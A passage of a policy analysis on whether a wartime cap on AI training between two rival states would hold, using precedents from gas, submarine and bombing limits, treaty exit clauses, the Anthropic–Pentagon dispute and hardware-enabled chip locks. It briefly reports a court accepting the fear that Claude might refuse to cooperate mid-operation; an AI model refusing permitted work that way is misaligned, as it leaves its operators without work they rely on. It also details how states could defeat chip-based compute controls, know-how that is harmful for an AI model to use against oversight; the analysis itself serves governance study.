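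Countries that could not retaliate with gas were less safe. Italy used gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, and Japan used it in China. Iraq used mustard gas and nerve agents in the 1980s to stop attacks by Iran, which had about three times its population. United Nations investigators confirmed the use of gas in 1984, but the Security Council imposed no penalty, and Iraq kept using it until the war ended in 1988. The breach was public, but the powers that could have punished Iraq did not want Iran to win.

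### The 1936 submarine rules

The London Protocol of 1936 barred submarines from sinking a merchant ship before putting its passengers and crew in a place of safety, unless the ship refused to stop or resisted a search. Lifeboats counted as a place of safety only if land or another ship was close enough to keep the people in them safe in the current weather. Britain, Germany, Japan and the United States all accepted these rules.

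The rules placed a heavy burden on submarines. A submarine survives by hiding, and if it surfaced to stop a ship, a single gun on that ship's deck could sink it. It also had no room for the people it was supposed to rescue. As with A and B's wartime cut, nearly all of this burden came in war.

The limits on submarine warfare lasted only a few hours after Britain entered the Second World War. On 3 September 1939, the day Britain declared war, a German submarine sank the liner *Athenia* without warning and killed more than 110 people. Hitler had forbidden such attacks, and the captain seems to have mistaken the liner for an armed ship. Germany denied responsibility. Britain could not know about Hitler's order or the captain's apparent mistake, and assumed that Germany had abandoned the rules.

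Britain armed its merchant ships and told them to report submarines by radio and, later, to ram them. Each step made surfacing more dangerous for submarines, and Germany loosened its orders in stages. By August 1940 Germany had declared the waters around Britain open to attack without warning. Britain could not hurt Germany much in return, because few German merchant ships were still at sea.

The US Navy ordered unrestricted air and submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941. Japan depended on imported oil, ore and food, and American submarines sank more than half of the merchant shipping it lost. After the war, the Nuremberg tribunal convicted Admiral Karl Dönitz, who had commanded Germany's submarines, but did not base his sentence on breaches of the submarine rules, citing a British order to sink ships on sight and American conduct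 in the Pacific.

### The bombing of cities

No treaty dealt properly with aerial bombing. The Hague rules of 1907 protected undefended towns, and lawyers drafted a code for air warfare in 1923 that governments never adopted. On 1 September 1939 President Franklin Roosevelt asked the warring states to promise publicly that they would not bomb civilians or unfortified cities. Britain, France and Germany all agreed on condition that their enemies did the same, although German aircraft were already bombing Polish towns.

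Britain, unlike Poland, could bomb German cities in return, and the restraint between Britain and Germany lasted about eight months. Many officers in the British air force believed that bombing could win a war by itself, so they saw a large gain in ending the restraint. Both governments also feared the other's bombers.

The day after Germany bombed the centre of Rotterdam in May 1940, Britain authorised attacks on industry in the Ruhr. On the night of 24 August, German crews dropped bombs on central London, apparently by mistake. Churchill sent bombers to Berlin the next night, and in September the German air force made London its main target.

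During the Second World War, people on the ground could see that a city had been bombed, but bombing was so inaccurate that they could hardly tell whether the target was a factory or a neighbourhood. In 1941 a British analysis of photographs found that only a third of the crews who thought they had attacked their target had come within five miles of it. In February 1942 Britain told its bombers to aim at the morale of German civilians, which made the distinction pointless. Allied bombing killed several hundred thousand German civilians, and German bombs and missiles killed about 60,000 people in Britain.

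### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned developing, producing or storing germs and toxins as weapons. Members could keep them for vaccines and other peaceful purposes, and nobody had the right to inspect. A state that suspected a breach could complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then greatly expanded its biological weapons programme. In 1973 it set up Biopreparat, an organisation that made medicines and vaccines as cover for work on weapons, and the programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. The military gain was doubtful, because germs act slowly, can spread to the attacker's own troops and would have added little to a nuclear attack. But some Soviet officials believed the United States had secretly continued the programme that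 President Richard Nixon ended in 1969, and they did not want to be behind.

In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. American intelligence agencies suspected a leak, but some respected American scientists found the Soviet account plausible, and the dispute went on for years. Western governments began to grasp the size of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who had directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. In 1992 Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme existed.

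Rivalry, the lack of inspections and a false belief about the United States were enough to lead the Soviet Union to cheat on the biological weapons ban, even though no war forced it to. A state cannot retaliate against a programme it has not found, and the United States had destroyed its own biological weapons.

### Why some limits held

| Case | Likely gain from breaking the limit | Could the victim reply in kind? | Outcome |
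|---|---|---|---|
| Gas on the Western Front, 1915 | Looked large | Yes, after five months | Broken |
| Gas between Britain and Germany, 1939–45 | Uncertain | Yes | Kept |
| Gas by the United States against Japan | Large in some battles | Barely | Kept |
| Gas by Iraq against Iran | Large | Barely | Broken |
| Submarines, Germany against Britain | Large | Barely | Broken |
| Submarines, United States against Japan | Large | Partly | Broken |
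| Bombing between Britain and Germany | Looked large | Yes | Broken after eight months |
| Soviet biological weapons | Doubtful | No | Broken in secret |

Fear of retaliation is the usual explanation for why armies did not use gas on European battlefields in the Second World War. It fits the gas attacks on Ethiopia, China and Iran, which could not retaliate in kind. The bombing of cities is evidence against it, because Britain and Germany could both retaliate, and their retaliation sped up the escalation instead of preventing it. Price and Tannenwald ask why states would fear retaliation with gas more than retaliation with incendiary bombs or submarines, which fear of retaliation alone does not explain.

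They also list wars in which states withheld gas from enemies who could not have retaliated in kind. Their best example is the American campaign against Japan, where gas would have been very effective against soldiers in caves and tunnels. Until May 1945, American leaders had some reason to worry that a gas war in the Pacific could spread to Europe. But they still withheld gas on Okinawa, where the fighting continued for six weeks after Germany surrendered. Vietnam, another of the examples, is less convincing because American troops used large amounts of tear gas there, though Washington did not count it as chemical warfare.

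The evidence is mixed on whether armies give up only weapons they don't much want. Gas fits this explanation, since the wind can blow it back, and masks and protective clothing work better against it than most defences do against other weapons. The submarine rules also fit, because they restricted a weapon that navies wanted badly and collapsed at once. But the Pacific islands count against this explanation too, as does the Soviet programme, which spent heavily on weapons of doubtful use. Price and Tannenwald add that military staffs often judged gas useful and never agreed on its value.

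In *Cooperation under Fire*, Legro (1995) used German, British, American and Soviet documents to argue that military culture shaped what governments wanted. He argued that a force is likely to keep a limit on a weapon that does not suit the way it prefers to fight. The German navy saw submarines as a main weapon against trade, whereas the British navy had built itself around battleships. Britain's bomber force existed to attack targets deep inside enemy territory. The armies on both sides disliked gas, which soldiers found awkward and unreliable.

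This explains why the same governments treated three weapons so differently. It explains the American submarine campaign less well. American submariners had trained mainly to attack warships, yet their navy dropped the rules on its first day of war. In 1915, armies with no tradition of gas warfare also took it up within months. A strong enough temptation seems able to change a military's habits quickly.

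Price's own explanation is a taboo, a shared belief that using gas is wrong whatever its military merits, though he and Tannenwald do not claim that it was the only cause. They argue that public disgust and the legal ban discouraged armies from preparing for gas warfare, so few were ready to use it in 1939. If so, the taboo was partly responsible for some of the restraint that looks like fear or military habit.

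Iraq is the obvious case against this explanation, along with the First World War, when gas was used despite a ban that was already 16 years old. Price and Tannenwald reply that Iraq did not admit to using gas until the last year of its war, and even then said it supported the general rule. *Taboo or Not Taboo* (Price 2013) makes the same argument about the gas attacks in Syria, where both sides denied responsibility. The taboo did not protect the victims in any of these cases, but the denials suggest that leaders thought gas would disgrace them. However, Syria's government also had reason to fear American air strikes, so it would have denied the attacks even if it felt no shame.

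Price and Tannenwald also suggest the taboo was weaker against peoples the attacker considered uncivilised. An American senator argued in the 1920s against a treaty that would stop the United States from gassing "the next savage race" it fought. Italy said the Ethiopians did not deserve the rank of a civilised nation. This helps explain Italy's use of gas in Ethiopia but makes American restraint in the Pacific war more puzzling, because American wartime propaganda routinely portrayed the Japanese as savages.

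No single explanation covers every case, and the table has too few rows to show how much each one matters. Two of the four explanations offer little help for A and B. Nobody regards large training runs as shameful, since companies announce them with pride, and armed forces that are hurrying to adopt AI have no habit of doing without it. The low value of the forbidden act could help only if a run above 10^23 FLOP made little difference in a war. Otherwise the wartime cut would depend mainly on fear of the response.

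### Limits on use and limits on development

Most of the rules that held in war restricted how armies used a weapon. The Geneva Protocol let Britain and Germany keep full stores of gas, which made their threats to retaliate believable. It also made restraint less risky, because a general who withheld gas in June could still use it in July if the war went badly.

A state that obeys a limit on developing a weapon during a war falls behind if its enemy is cheating, and may not find out until the enemy has the weapon. States have rarely tested such limits in war. The London naval treaty of 1930 limited both the size of fleets and how submarines could be used. The caps on fleet size expired at the end of 1936, before any of the main parties were at war with each other. The submarine clause had no end date, and the 1936 protocol repeated it.

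Syria provided one of the few wartime tests. In 2013, during its civil war, it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans making, keeping and using chemical weapons, and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. International inspectors later concluded that Syrian aircraft had dropped sarin in 2017 and chlorine in 2018. The inspections removed most of what Syria had declared, but they did not prevent a government fighting for survival from attacking with what it had kept or could still make.

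The Soviet programme is the more worrying precedent for A and B because the cheating was so large and lasted so long. Biopreparat could hide because a vaccine plant and a weapons plant need similar equipment. Data centres can also be used for both permitted and banned work, but the MIRI researchers' draft treaty would put inspectors inside them, whereas the convention had no inspectors. Secret research on algorithms would be a closer parallel to Biopreparat.

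A training cap has one advantage over the biological ban, because a state could respond to a breach faster. The United States would have needed years to rebuild its biological weapons, but if B kept its chips, it could answer a breach with its own training run in about three weeks. The idle chips would therefore deter a breach, as stored gas deterred gas attacks in the Second World War. This is a reason against requiring B to dismantle its chips when war breaks out, even though such a rule would look stricter.

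Limits on use have the better record, but that record comes mostly from gas. A breach is much harder to recognise when a drone may or may not have chosen its own target. If A and B limited only the military use of AI, the limit might therefore fail as the pledges on bombing did, when neither side could tell mistakes from policy.

### Limits that AI companies set for themselves

AI companies have also made promises and come under pressure to drop them. Their record is weaker evidence of what states would do, because a company has no army, must obey its government and risks losing customers rather than a war. Most company promises are also one-sided, whereas a state here would hold back only if its rival did.

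*Code, Command, and Conflict* (Mishra, Pandey and colleagues, 2025), a paper by a Harvard study group, reports that Google, Meta and OpenAI at first banned military use of their models and later removed the bans. Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards against catastrophe. In February 2026 it narrowed that pledge, and now promises to delay a dangerous model only while it believes it has a significant lead, according to Axios (*Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*). The new promise loosens under pressure instead of tightening, because it lapses when competition becomes close, which is when a company would most want to rush.

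Anthropic was more stubborn about military use. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon asked the company in the autumn of 2025 to remove every restriction on Claude and allow all lawful uses. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for either. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see directly how the Pentagon used the model.

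At the meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called the company's concerns understandable but said other suppliers would never hold a veto over his department. Axios reports that OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns, while critics said its agreement allowed a wide range of military uses. Whatever OpenAI's terms allow, the Pentagon still had an AI supplier after Anthropic's refusal.

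Anthropic sued, and the courts have disagreed with each other. In April a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the Pentagon's decision while the case continued. According to MeriTalk, the court weighed one company's financial losses against having judges manage the supply of military AI "during an active military conflict". In August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism, but noted that the Pentagon remained free to choose its suppliers.

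The Pentagon had also acted under a second law, and on 25 September the Washington court upheld that action two to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that the majority did not require hostile intent. The majority accepted as reasonable the Pentagon's fear that people might die if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* reports that the majority also found that the company's refusal of a contract term, not its public advocacy, had led to the ban.

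In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expects the court to agree, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive (Morse 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

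Even if Anthropic won its case completely, the Pentagon would not have to accept its limits, because the case is about whether the government may punish a supplier for insisting on them. The April decision gives China more reason to doubt American courts in wartime, although Lin's ruling shows that they do not always defer to the government.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told CNBC on 20 November that the department no longer used Claude for "war activities", according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The page, relaying CNBC's reporting, also says the military had used Claude in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed. Michael complained that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. The limits he described are much broader than the two restrictions Lin described, so the two sides still don't agree publicly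 on what the dispute is about.

Anthropic has lost business by keeping its two limits. It says the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, a Romanian report that relays Reuters and Al Jazeera. The company could still sell shares to the public in November, but a government that kept a limit while losing a war would have no comparable way to recover.

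Hegseth's objection to a supplier's veto would apply more strongly to Chinese inspectors in American data centres. But China, as the United States' main rival, could offer to restrain itself in return, which Anthropic could not. Anthropic was asking the Pentagon to give up a military option for nothing, so its failure to get agreement is weak evidence about whether the Pentagon would give one up in exchange for Chinese restraint.

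## Leaving or suspending a treaty when war comes

Most treaties give a state a lawful way to escape their limits, so it does not always have to cheat. Treaties differ in what they allow once a state is at war, and that difference can affect what governments do long before any fighting starts.

### Suspension clauses and lock-in clauses

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the battleships and aircraft carriers of Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy. Under Article XXII, a member that went to war could suspend most of its obligations until the fighting ended if it thought the war affected its naval defence and told the other members. The others would then consult on temporary changes, and if they failed to agree, each could suspend the limits too. The Second London Naval Treaty, which Britain, France and the United States signed in 1936, also let a member at war suspend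 any or all of its obligations.

Two obligations in the 1922 naval treaty stayed in force even when a member at war suspended the rest. A member could not turn ships it had agreed to scrap back into warships. Article XVII also forbade a member at war to use warships that its yards were building for another country, as Britain had done in August 1914 with two battleships meant for the Ottoman Empire. That rule had no effect in peacetime, so it is a small precedent for a limit that tightens in war. But it covered only a few ships, and a member that had suspended the other limits could build its own.

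No member seems to have used Article XXII before the treaty ended in December 1936, so the gold standard is better evidence of whether governments restore a limit they have suspended.

A lock-in clause, by contrast, stops a withdrawal from taking effect during armed conflict. The Geneva Conventions let a state leave on a year's notice, but a state that gives notice during a conflict has to keep complying until peace comes and it has sent its prisoners home. The Ottawa Convention of 1997, which bans anti-personnel mines, requires six months' notice. Under Article 20(3), if the state is at war when the six months run out, "the withdrawal shall not take effect before the end of the armed conflict" (quoted in Robert Kolb, *Ukraine's Suspension of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention*, Lieber Institute, 2026).

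The small difference between those two clauses would matter to A if it gave notice in January and war broke out in March. Under the Geneva wording, A would be free the following January, because it was at peace when it gave notice. Under the Ottawa wording, A would have to stay if it was still at war in July, when its six months' notice ends, so a state has to foresee a war at least six months ahead to escape that clause.

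| Treaty | Notice needed to leave | What changes in war |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | Two years, with no exit before the end of 1936 | A member at war may suspend most limits |
| Geneva Conventions (1949) | One year | Notice given during a conflict has no effect until peace |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | Three months | Nothing stated |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | Six months | Nothing stated |
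| Ottawa Convention (1997) | Six months | No exit if the state is at war when the notice expires |
| New START (2010) | Three months | Nothing stated |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017) | One year | No exit if the state is at war when the notice expires |

### The mine ban after Russia's invasion

In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they were leaving the Ottawa mine ban. All five border Russia, which never joined the ban and used at least 13 types of anti-personnel mine in Ukraine after invading in February 2022. They feared fighting Russia without a weapon that it would use against them. The treaty's lock-in clause did not apply to them because they were at peace. Poland's withdrawal, the last, took effect on 20 February 2026, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026).

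Some of these states have since made plans to rearm. Poland intends to acquire almost 15 million mines from domestic manufacturers, and Finland plans to start producing a million in 2028, according to *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (The National, 2026), which reports on an annual survey by the campaign against mines.

Ukraine had joined the mine ban in 2006 and was already at war, so it could not leave in the same way. The Lieber Institute's *Tentative Remarks on Ukraine's Suspension of the Ottawa Convention* (2025) describes Ukraine's case. Inna Zavorotko and Oleksii Plotnikov, two lawyers in the country's defence ministry, wrote it in a personal capacity. Between 2015 and 2020, while fighting Russian-backed forces in the east, Ukraine cut its stock of mines from about 5.6 million to 3.4 million. In 2016 and 2018 it asked for a solution for members attacked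 by non-members, but according to the lawyers it got no response.

On 29 June 2025 President Volodymyr Zelensky signed a decree on withdrawing from the treaty. The government then switched to a suspension, and 299 of the 334 members of parliament present voted for it, with none against. On 18 July Ukraine told the UN that the suspension had taken effect the day before. According to a note to the bill, this would allow "unlimited use of necessary types of weapons" until the threat had passed, and Ukraine intended to comply again afterwards. The bill also listed many criteria for deciding when the war was over. The Bank of England's repeated delays after 1815 suggest that a government might use such a list to put off complying again.

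### Whether war counts as changed circumstances

The mine ban has no clause on suspension, so Ukraine relied on the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which sets general rules for treaties. Article 62 lets a state leave or suspend a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis for their consent, and the change radically transforms what they still have to do under the treaty. Ukraine argued that it had joined the mine ban relying on the Budapest Memorandum of 1994, in which Russia, Britain and the United States promised not to use force against it.

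In *Challenging Ukraine's Mine Ban Treaty "Suspension"* (2025), Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic answered that members of the mine ban promise "never under any circumstances" to use mines, wording that came from the Chemical Weapons Convention and covers war as well as peace. They added that Ukraine could have foreseen some kind of war when it joined, though it may not have expected an invasion on this scale. They also cited Article 73 of the Vienna Convention, which says that the convention does not prejudge questions arising from the outbreak of hostilities between states. A standard legal commentary interprets this as making war an exception to Article 62.

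The argument from Article 73 does not show that Ukraine is barred from suspending the mine ban. If the Vienna Convention leaves the effects of war aside, Ukraine cannot rely on Article 62, but Article 73 does not forbid a suspension either, so the answer would depend on customary law and on the mine ban itself. The lock-in clause is the stronger objection because it applies to members that try to leave during a war, which shows that the negotiators foresaw war.

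Kolb is more sympathetic to Ukraine. He thinks it may have consented to the treaty on the unstated condition that it would not have to fight at a disadvantage against a non-member willing to use mines. But he adds that no international tribunal has accepted an argument from changed circumstances since the Vienna Convention came into force. Even with a valid claim, Ukraine could not suspend the treaty immediately, because it would have to follow a procedure that gives other members time to object. It also could not cite Russia's use of mines as a breach, because Russia was not a member of the treaty.

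The members met in Geneva in December 2025. Norway, Belgium, Austria, Switzerland, New Zealand and Colombia were among those that had formally objected to the suspension. The members stated in their final report that "The Convention does not allow the suspension of its operation", according to *States Parties Affirm*, an account by NPA, a Norwegian aid organisation that clears mines. They also called on Ukraine to keep working within the treaty. They could do little more because, as Zavorotko and Plotnikov had noted, the members' meeting has no power to judge violations.

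Ukraine does not seem to have changed its policy. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports that it acquired, produced and used newly assembled mines, including types dropped by drones, in the period covered by the latest annual survey. No court appears to have ruled on the suspension. The members scheduled their next meeting for 30 November to 4 December 2026, according to the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *Twenty-Third Meeting of the States Parties*.

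The lock-in clause therefore kept Ukraine formally in the treaty and made its position legally awkward, but it did not stop Ukraine from using mines. It may still have had some effect, since a government that says it will return has a reason not to build a permanent mine industry. No one can know how many more mines Ukraine would have laid without the clause.

A and B's agreement specifies what happens to the cap in a war between them, so neither could call such a war unforeseen. They would probably have more room to argue that war allowed them to leave or suspend a constant cap that did not mention it. In August 1941, for example, President Roosevelt cited the war in Europe to suspend a convention on how heavily merchant ships could be loaded. Zavorotko and Plotnikov concede that this precedent hardly fits a weapons treaty that states wrote with war in mind.

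Finke suggests that Article 62 might also apply if a non-member gained a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members. But if the agreement named that possibility as a reason for leaving, a member could no longer claim it was unforeseen.

A and B would also have a way out that Ukraine lacked. Under the Vienna Convention, a serious breach by one party can entitle the other to suspend a treaty, except for provisions in humanitarian treaties that protect people. If B trained above the cap, A could probably lawfully stop complying, as reciprocity requires. But A could treat a slow shutdown by B as a deliberate breach, and no court would rule in time.

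### How a lock-in clause moves exit earlier

Suppose A would lose 2 by leaving the agreement, mostly because B would then show less restraint, and would lose 20 by having to stay in it during a war. Without a lock-in clause, A can wait and leave if war comes, but with one it has to decide while still at peace. The expected loss from staying is then 20 times the chance of war, so A should leave once it puts that chance above 10%. A clause meant to keep A in the agreement during a war can therefore lead it to leave during a scare, even if war never comes.

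The notice period makes this worse. If A must give six months' notice and be out before war starts, it has to act on whatever signs of war it can see six months ahead. With a year's notice, it has to act on even weaker signs. When B sees A give notice, it may conclude that A expects a war, and start preparing for one or even attack before the notice expires.

The five withdrawals of 2025 fit this pattern, but the lock-in clause may not have caused them. The mine ban covers production and stockpiling as well as use, and Finland's factories will not start work until 2028. A state that wants mines on the first day of a war has to leave years beforehand, with or without a lock-in clause. Under a training cap, by contrast, A and B would keep their chips, and a run at 10^24 FLOP takes about three weeks, so they would have little need to leave early to prepare. If they did leave early, the lock-in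 clause would be a more likely reason.

Ukraine's decision to suspend is also weaker evidence than it looks. In February 2023, a year into its invasion, Russia suspended New START, its last treaty with the United States limiting long-range nuclear weapons. That treaty had no clause on suspension either, but it let Russia withdraw on three months' notice, even in wartime. Russia still chose to suspend, refusing inspections but saying it would stay within the limits on numbers. Suspending a treaty seems to do a government less political damage than leaving it, so some states at war would suspend even without a lock-in clause. A could do the same by sending B's inspectors home and insisting that it was still observing the cap, which B could no longer check.

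Much of the pressure on the mine ban came from Russia being outside it. Ukraine got no restraint from Russia in return for its own, and neither would Poland. A and B avoid this problem by applying the lower cap only to a war with each other. A treaty that tightened its limits for any member in any war would have forced the United States to cut its training runs tenfold during the war with Iran. Iran could have ignored the treaty as a non-member, and China, at peace, could have kept training with ten times as much computation as the United States, which no American government would accept for long.

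Limiting the cut to wars between members would remove this absurdity, but an ally of A outside the agreement could still train the models that A had promised not to train and share them with A. And if the agreement lapsed once an outsider joined the war, as the gas ban of 1899 did, A could end its obligations by bringing such an ally into the war.

In a treaty with many members, a lock-in clause also binds the state that is surprised by a war more tightly than the state that plans it. An attacker could give notice, wait six months and then invade a neighbour that was still in the treaty and could no longer leave. The notice would give the neighbour some warning, but it would not be clear evidence of a planned attack, because none of the five states that left the mine ban in 2025 was planning to invade anyone. This imbalance matters less between A and B, since A's departure would free B as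 well.

Not every state at war tries to leave or suspend its treaties. Lebanon joined the mine ban in 2026 "amid ongoing conflict on its own territory", according to a Norwegian speaker in NPA's *Intersessional meetings of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention Geneva, 15-18 June 2026* (2026), and so accepted the lock-in clause when the clause was most likely to apply. But Lebanon has suffered from mines for decades and does not seem to have relied on them for its defence, so it was probably giving up little. A government that was losing a war and thought a larger AI model might save it would be in a position more like Ukraine's than Lebanon's.

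Lawyers disagree about which clauses are more likely to deter states from such treaties. Kolb worries about clauses that lock states in, whereas Human Rights Watch's *States Should Protect Civilians, Defend International Law* (2025) argues that governments will not bother to negotiate if others can suspend their promises at will.

### Four months' notice or twelve

The two most detailed sets of proposed terms for leaving an AI agreement are very different, and neither includes a special rule for war. Finke's agreement would last five years, while a new organisation worked out when it would be safe to relax the cap. A state could leave earlier, on four months' notice, if extraordinary events justified it.

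Finke arrived at four months by imagining that a state that never signed, and is far behind, gets enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts building a data centre for them. The members need to be free of the limit before that state can overtake them. Finke assumes that the limit is roughly what one American data centre contributes to a frontier training run. The fastest plan for a one-gigawatt data centre, enough for several hundred thousand H100s, allows 12 months for construction, but the fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre is about four months. If members have to give four months' notice, they can be out by the time even a very quick rival has finished building.

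Four months' notice would be fairly short for a treaty. It falls at the 28th percentile of the notice periods in 86 international agreements that the political scientist Barbara Koremenos and a co-author studied in 2010.

Finke's calculation depends on the size of the cap, as he acknowledges, because smaller data centres may take less time to build. A and B's cap is so small that an outsider could reach it with about a thousand chips, which would fit in an existing building. The outsider could start within weeks and finish three weeks later. By Finke's reasoning, A and B's notice period should be much shorter than four months. He also assumes that the members cannot reliably prevent or predict an outsider's build-up. If their monitoring gave them early warning, they could give notice sooner and accept a longer wait.

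In a war between members, B needs to know how long it will have to respond if A leaves the treaty and sprints, meaning that A trains the largest model it can as soon as it is free to. If B has kept its chips, it can start its own run on the same day as A, and a month's notice would be enough to prepare the data and the engineers. If B has dismantled its chips or never built enough data centres, it might need four months to a year. Four months' notice would therefore keep a sprint from catching B unprepared if B has idle capacity, but might not otherwise.

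All this assumes that A keeps to the cap until its notice expires. Normally A does so because B would otherwise stop cooperating, but A has already accepted that outcome by giving notice. Suppose the temptations of 5 a year in peace and 30 in war build up evenly, and B does not discover the cheating before the notice expires. Breaking the cap during a four-month notice period would then gain A about 1.7 in peacetime and 10 in war. Over twelve months it would gain 5 or 30. To deter A, some penalty other than the end of the agreement, such as sanctions or the anger of its allies, would have to outweigh that gain. A longer notice period therefore gives A more reason to ignore it, although it also gives B more time to prepare.

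Governments seem to wait out a treaty's notice period when the delay does them little harm. The five states that left the mine ban were at peace, and all had to wait the full six months. In December 2001, while fighting in Afghanistan, the United States gave notice that it was leaving the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which restricted defences against long-range missiles. It waited six months and started work on interceptor silos in Alaska within days of the withdrawal taking effect. The interceptors would take years to build and had nothing to do with the war, so the delay mattered little.

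North Korea announced in 1993 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, then halted its withdrawal one day before the three-month notice period ended. When it announced its withdrawal again in January 2003, it claimed that it had to give only the one remaining day of notice. Ukraine gave no notice. A wartime government that could train a useful model in three weeks would probably find a four-month wait intolerable, since it might lose a campaign in that time.

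Scher and colleagues take almost the opposite approach from Finke. Their draft treaty has no end date, and a state may leave if it decides that extraordinary events have "jeopardized the supreme interests of its country", a phrase from older arms treaties. It must give 12 months' notice and, during that year, help the other members ensure that it cannot train or run dangerous AI after it leaves. All its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment must either go to places the treaty's council approves or be made permanently inoperable, under supervision. After it leaves, the other members may still sabotage or bomb its AI projects if they find credible evidence that it is trying to build superintelligence.

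Finke's terms leave a departing state free to race four months later, while the draft treaty makes it give up the means of racing. For anyone who fears superintelligence, the draft treaty's terms are an obvious improvement, and in peacetime they might work. They remove nearly every military reason for leaving lawfully.

These withdrawal terms would not work in a war between the treaty's two main parties. The United States would have to surrender or disable its chips under the eyes of Chinese officials while fighting China. No government would do that, so one that wanted to train larger models would skip the notice and break the treaty. The threat of attack would do little more to deter it, because China would already have strong reasons to bomb American data centres. Scher and colleagues admit that their terms go beyond any they could find in earlier treaties, and that sanctions did not stop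 North Korea after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Finke would drop the right to withdraw altogether if no outsider could build frontier AI. Under the Vienna Convention, a state usually cannot leave a treaty that has no withdrawal clause unless the parties meant to allow it. He bases this advice partly on the Washington Naval Treaty, which was relatively successful compared with other agreements where exits led to disputes. But in December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave that treaty at the earliest date allowed. The treaty's members also knew that Article XXII would free them from most of the limits if war came before then, which must have made it easier to give up the right to leave. A and B would have no such reassurance, because a wartime cut with a lock-in clause would require them to stay in the agreement and accept a stricter limit.

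## Ways to make a wartime promise more believable

Treaty wording will not stop A from breaking its promise to make the wartime cut if A gains more by cheating than it later loses. Before a war, A and B could try to reduce that gain, help each other notice a breach sooner, or increase what the cheater loses.

### Chips that enforce the cap

One way to reduce the gain from breaking a limit is to build the limit into the chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a proposed design that seals each AI chip in a tamper-resistant case with a separate secure processor. That processor could report what the chip had been doing or block computations that broke agreed rules.

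These two uses lead to two kinds of agreement. In a verification agreement, the processors only report, so a state can still break the rules, but its rival will see it. In a ruleset agreement, the chips block forbidden runs and accept new rules only if all or most members digitally sign them.

A ruleset could tighten the cap automatically in a war. Permission to train at 10^24 FLOP could expire every month unless both A and B renewed it, and chips without permission would be limited to 10^23 FLOP. If war began, B could lower the cap just by not renewing. Aarne and Petrie discuss expiring rules and a stricter fallback, though not for this purpose, and warn that early versions probably could not include the fallback. B could also refuse to renew in peacetime to force a concession from A.

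Even so, Aarne and Petrie conclude that verification alone would probably be more stable. In their model, keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each state and winning an AI race is worth U. If one state defects, both race. With probability p the race ends in a catastrophe, which is worth 0, and so is losing. If w is the chance that the first defector wins a race that avoids catastrophe, a state complies when

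U × (1 − p) × w < 1

They assume that U is at most 1.5 and p at least 10%. A state then complies unless defecting first gives it about a 74% chance of winning. If U is 2 instead, 56% is enough to make it defect. (They also say that no head start would make defection pay once p exceeds 1/U. By their own formula the threshold is 1 − 1/U, which is a third rather than two-thirds when U is 1.5.)

The two agreements give different values of w. If A breaks a verification agreement, B can respond at once because its own chips have no locks, so w stays near 50%. Under a ruleset, if A secretly learns how to unlock its chips, B's chips stay locked until B learns how to do the same, so A can build a lead. Aarne and Petrie would prefer the ruleset if a brief breach could be decisive. But with almost immediate detection, the breach would have to succeed within hours, which they did not find plausible in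 2025.

Aarne and Petrie's result depends on complying being worth 1, because they assume that cooperation preserves the existing balance of power. A government that is losing a war has no such balance to preserve. If complying is worth only 0.6 to A and their other numbers stay the same, A defects if w is above 44%, so it would cheat even if B responded instantly. They also admit that states would rather lose to a rival than suffer a catastrophe, so counting the two as equally bad makes defection look less tempting than it is.

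In war, locks could keep working after the inspectors had left, but only if their tamper protection held. A would have the chips, and its best engineers could try to break the locks with nobody watching. Aarne and Petrie doubt that the protection could withstand attack without some inspections.

A could also prepare in peacetime by slipping doctored chips through the factory. Aarne and Petrie suggest thoroughly testing perhaps one finished device in a thousand, which would give a 63% chance of catching a doctored batch of 1,000. A batch of 200 would escape the tests 82% of the time and could still complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in about four months. Other safeguards, such as cameras in the factories and random allocation of chips to buyers, would lower A's odds of success. A and B would also have to retrofit or give up the ordinary chips they already own.

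### Monitoring between enemies

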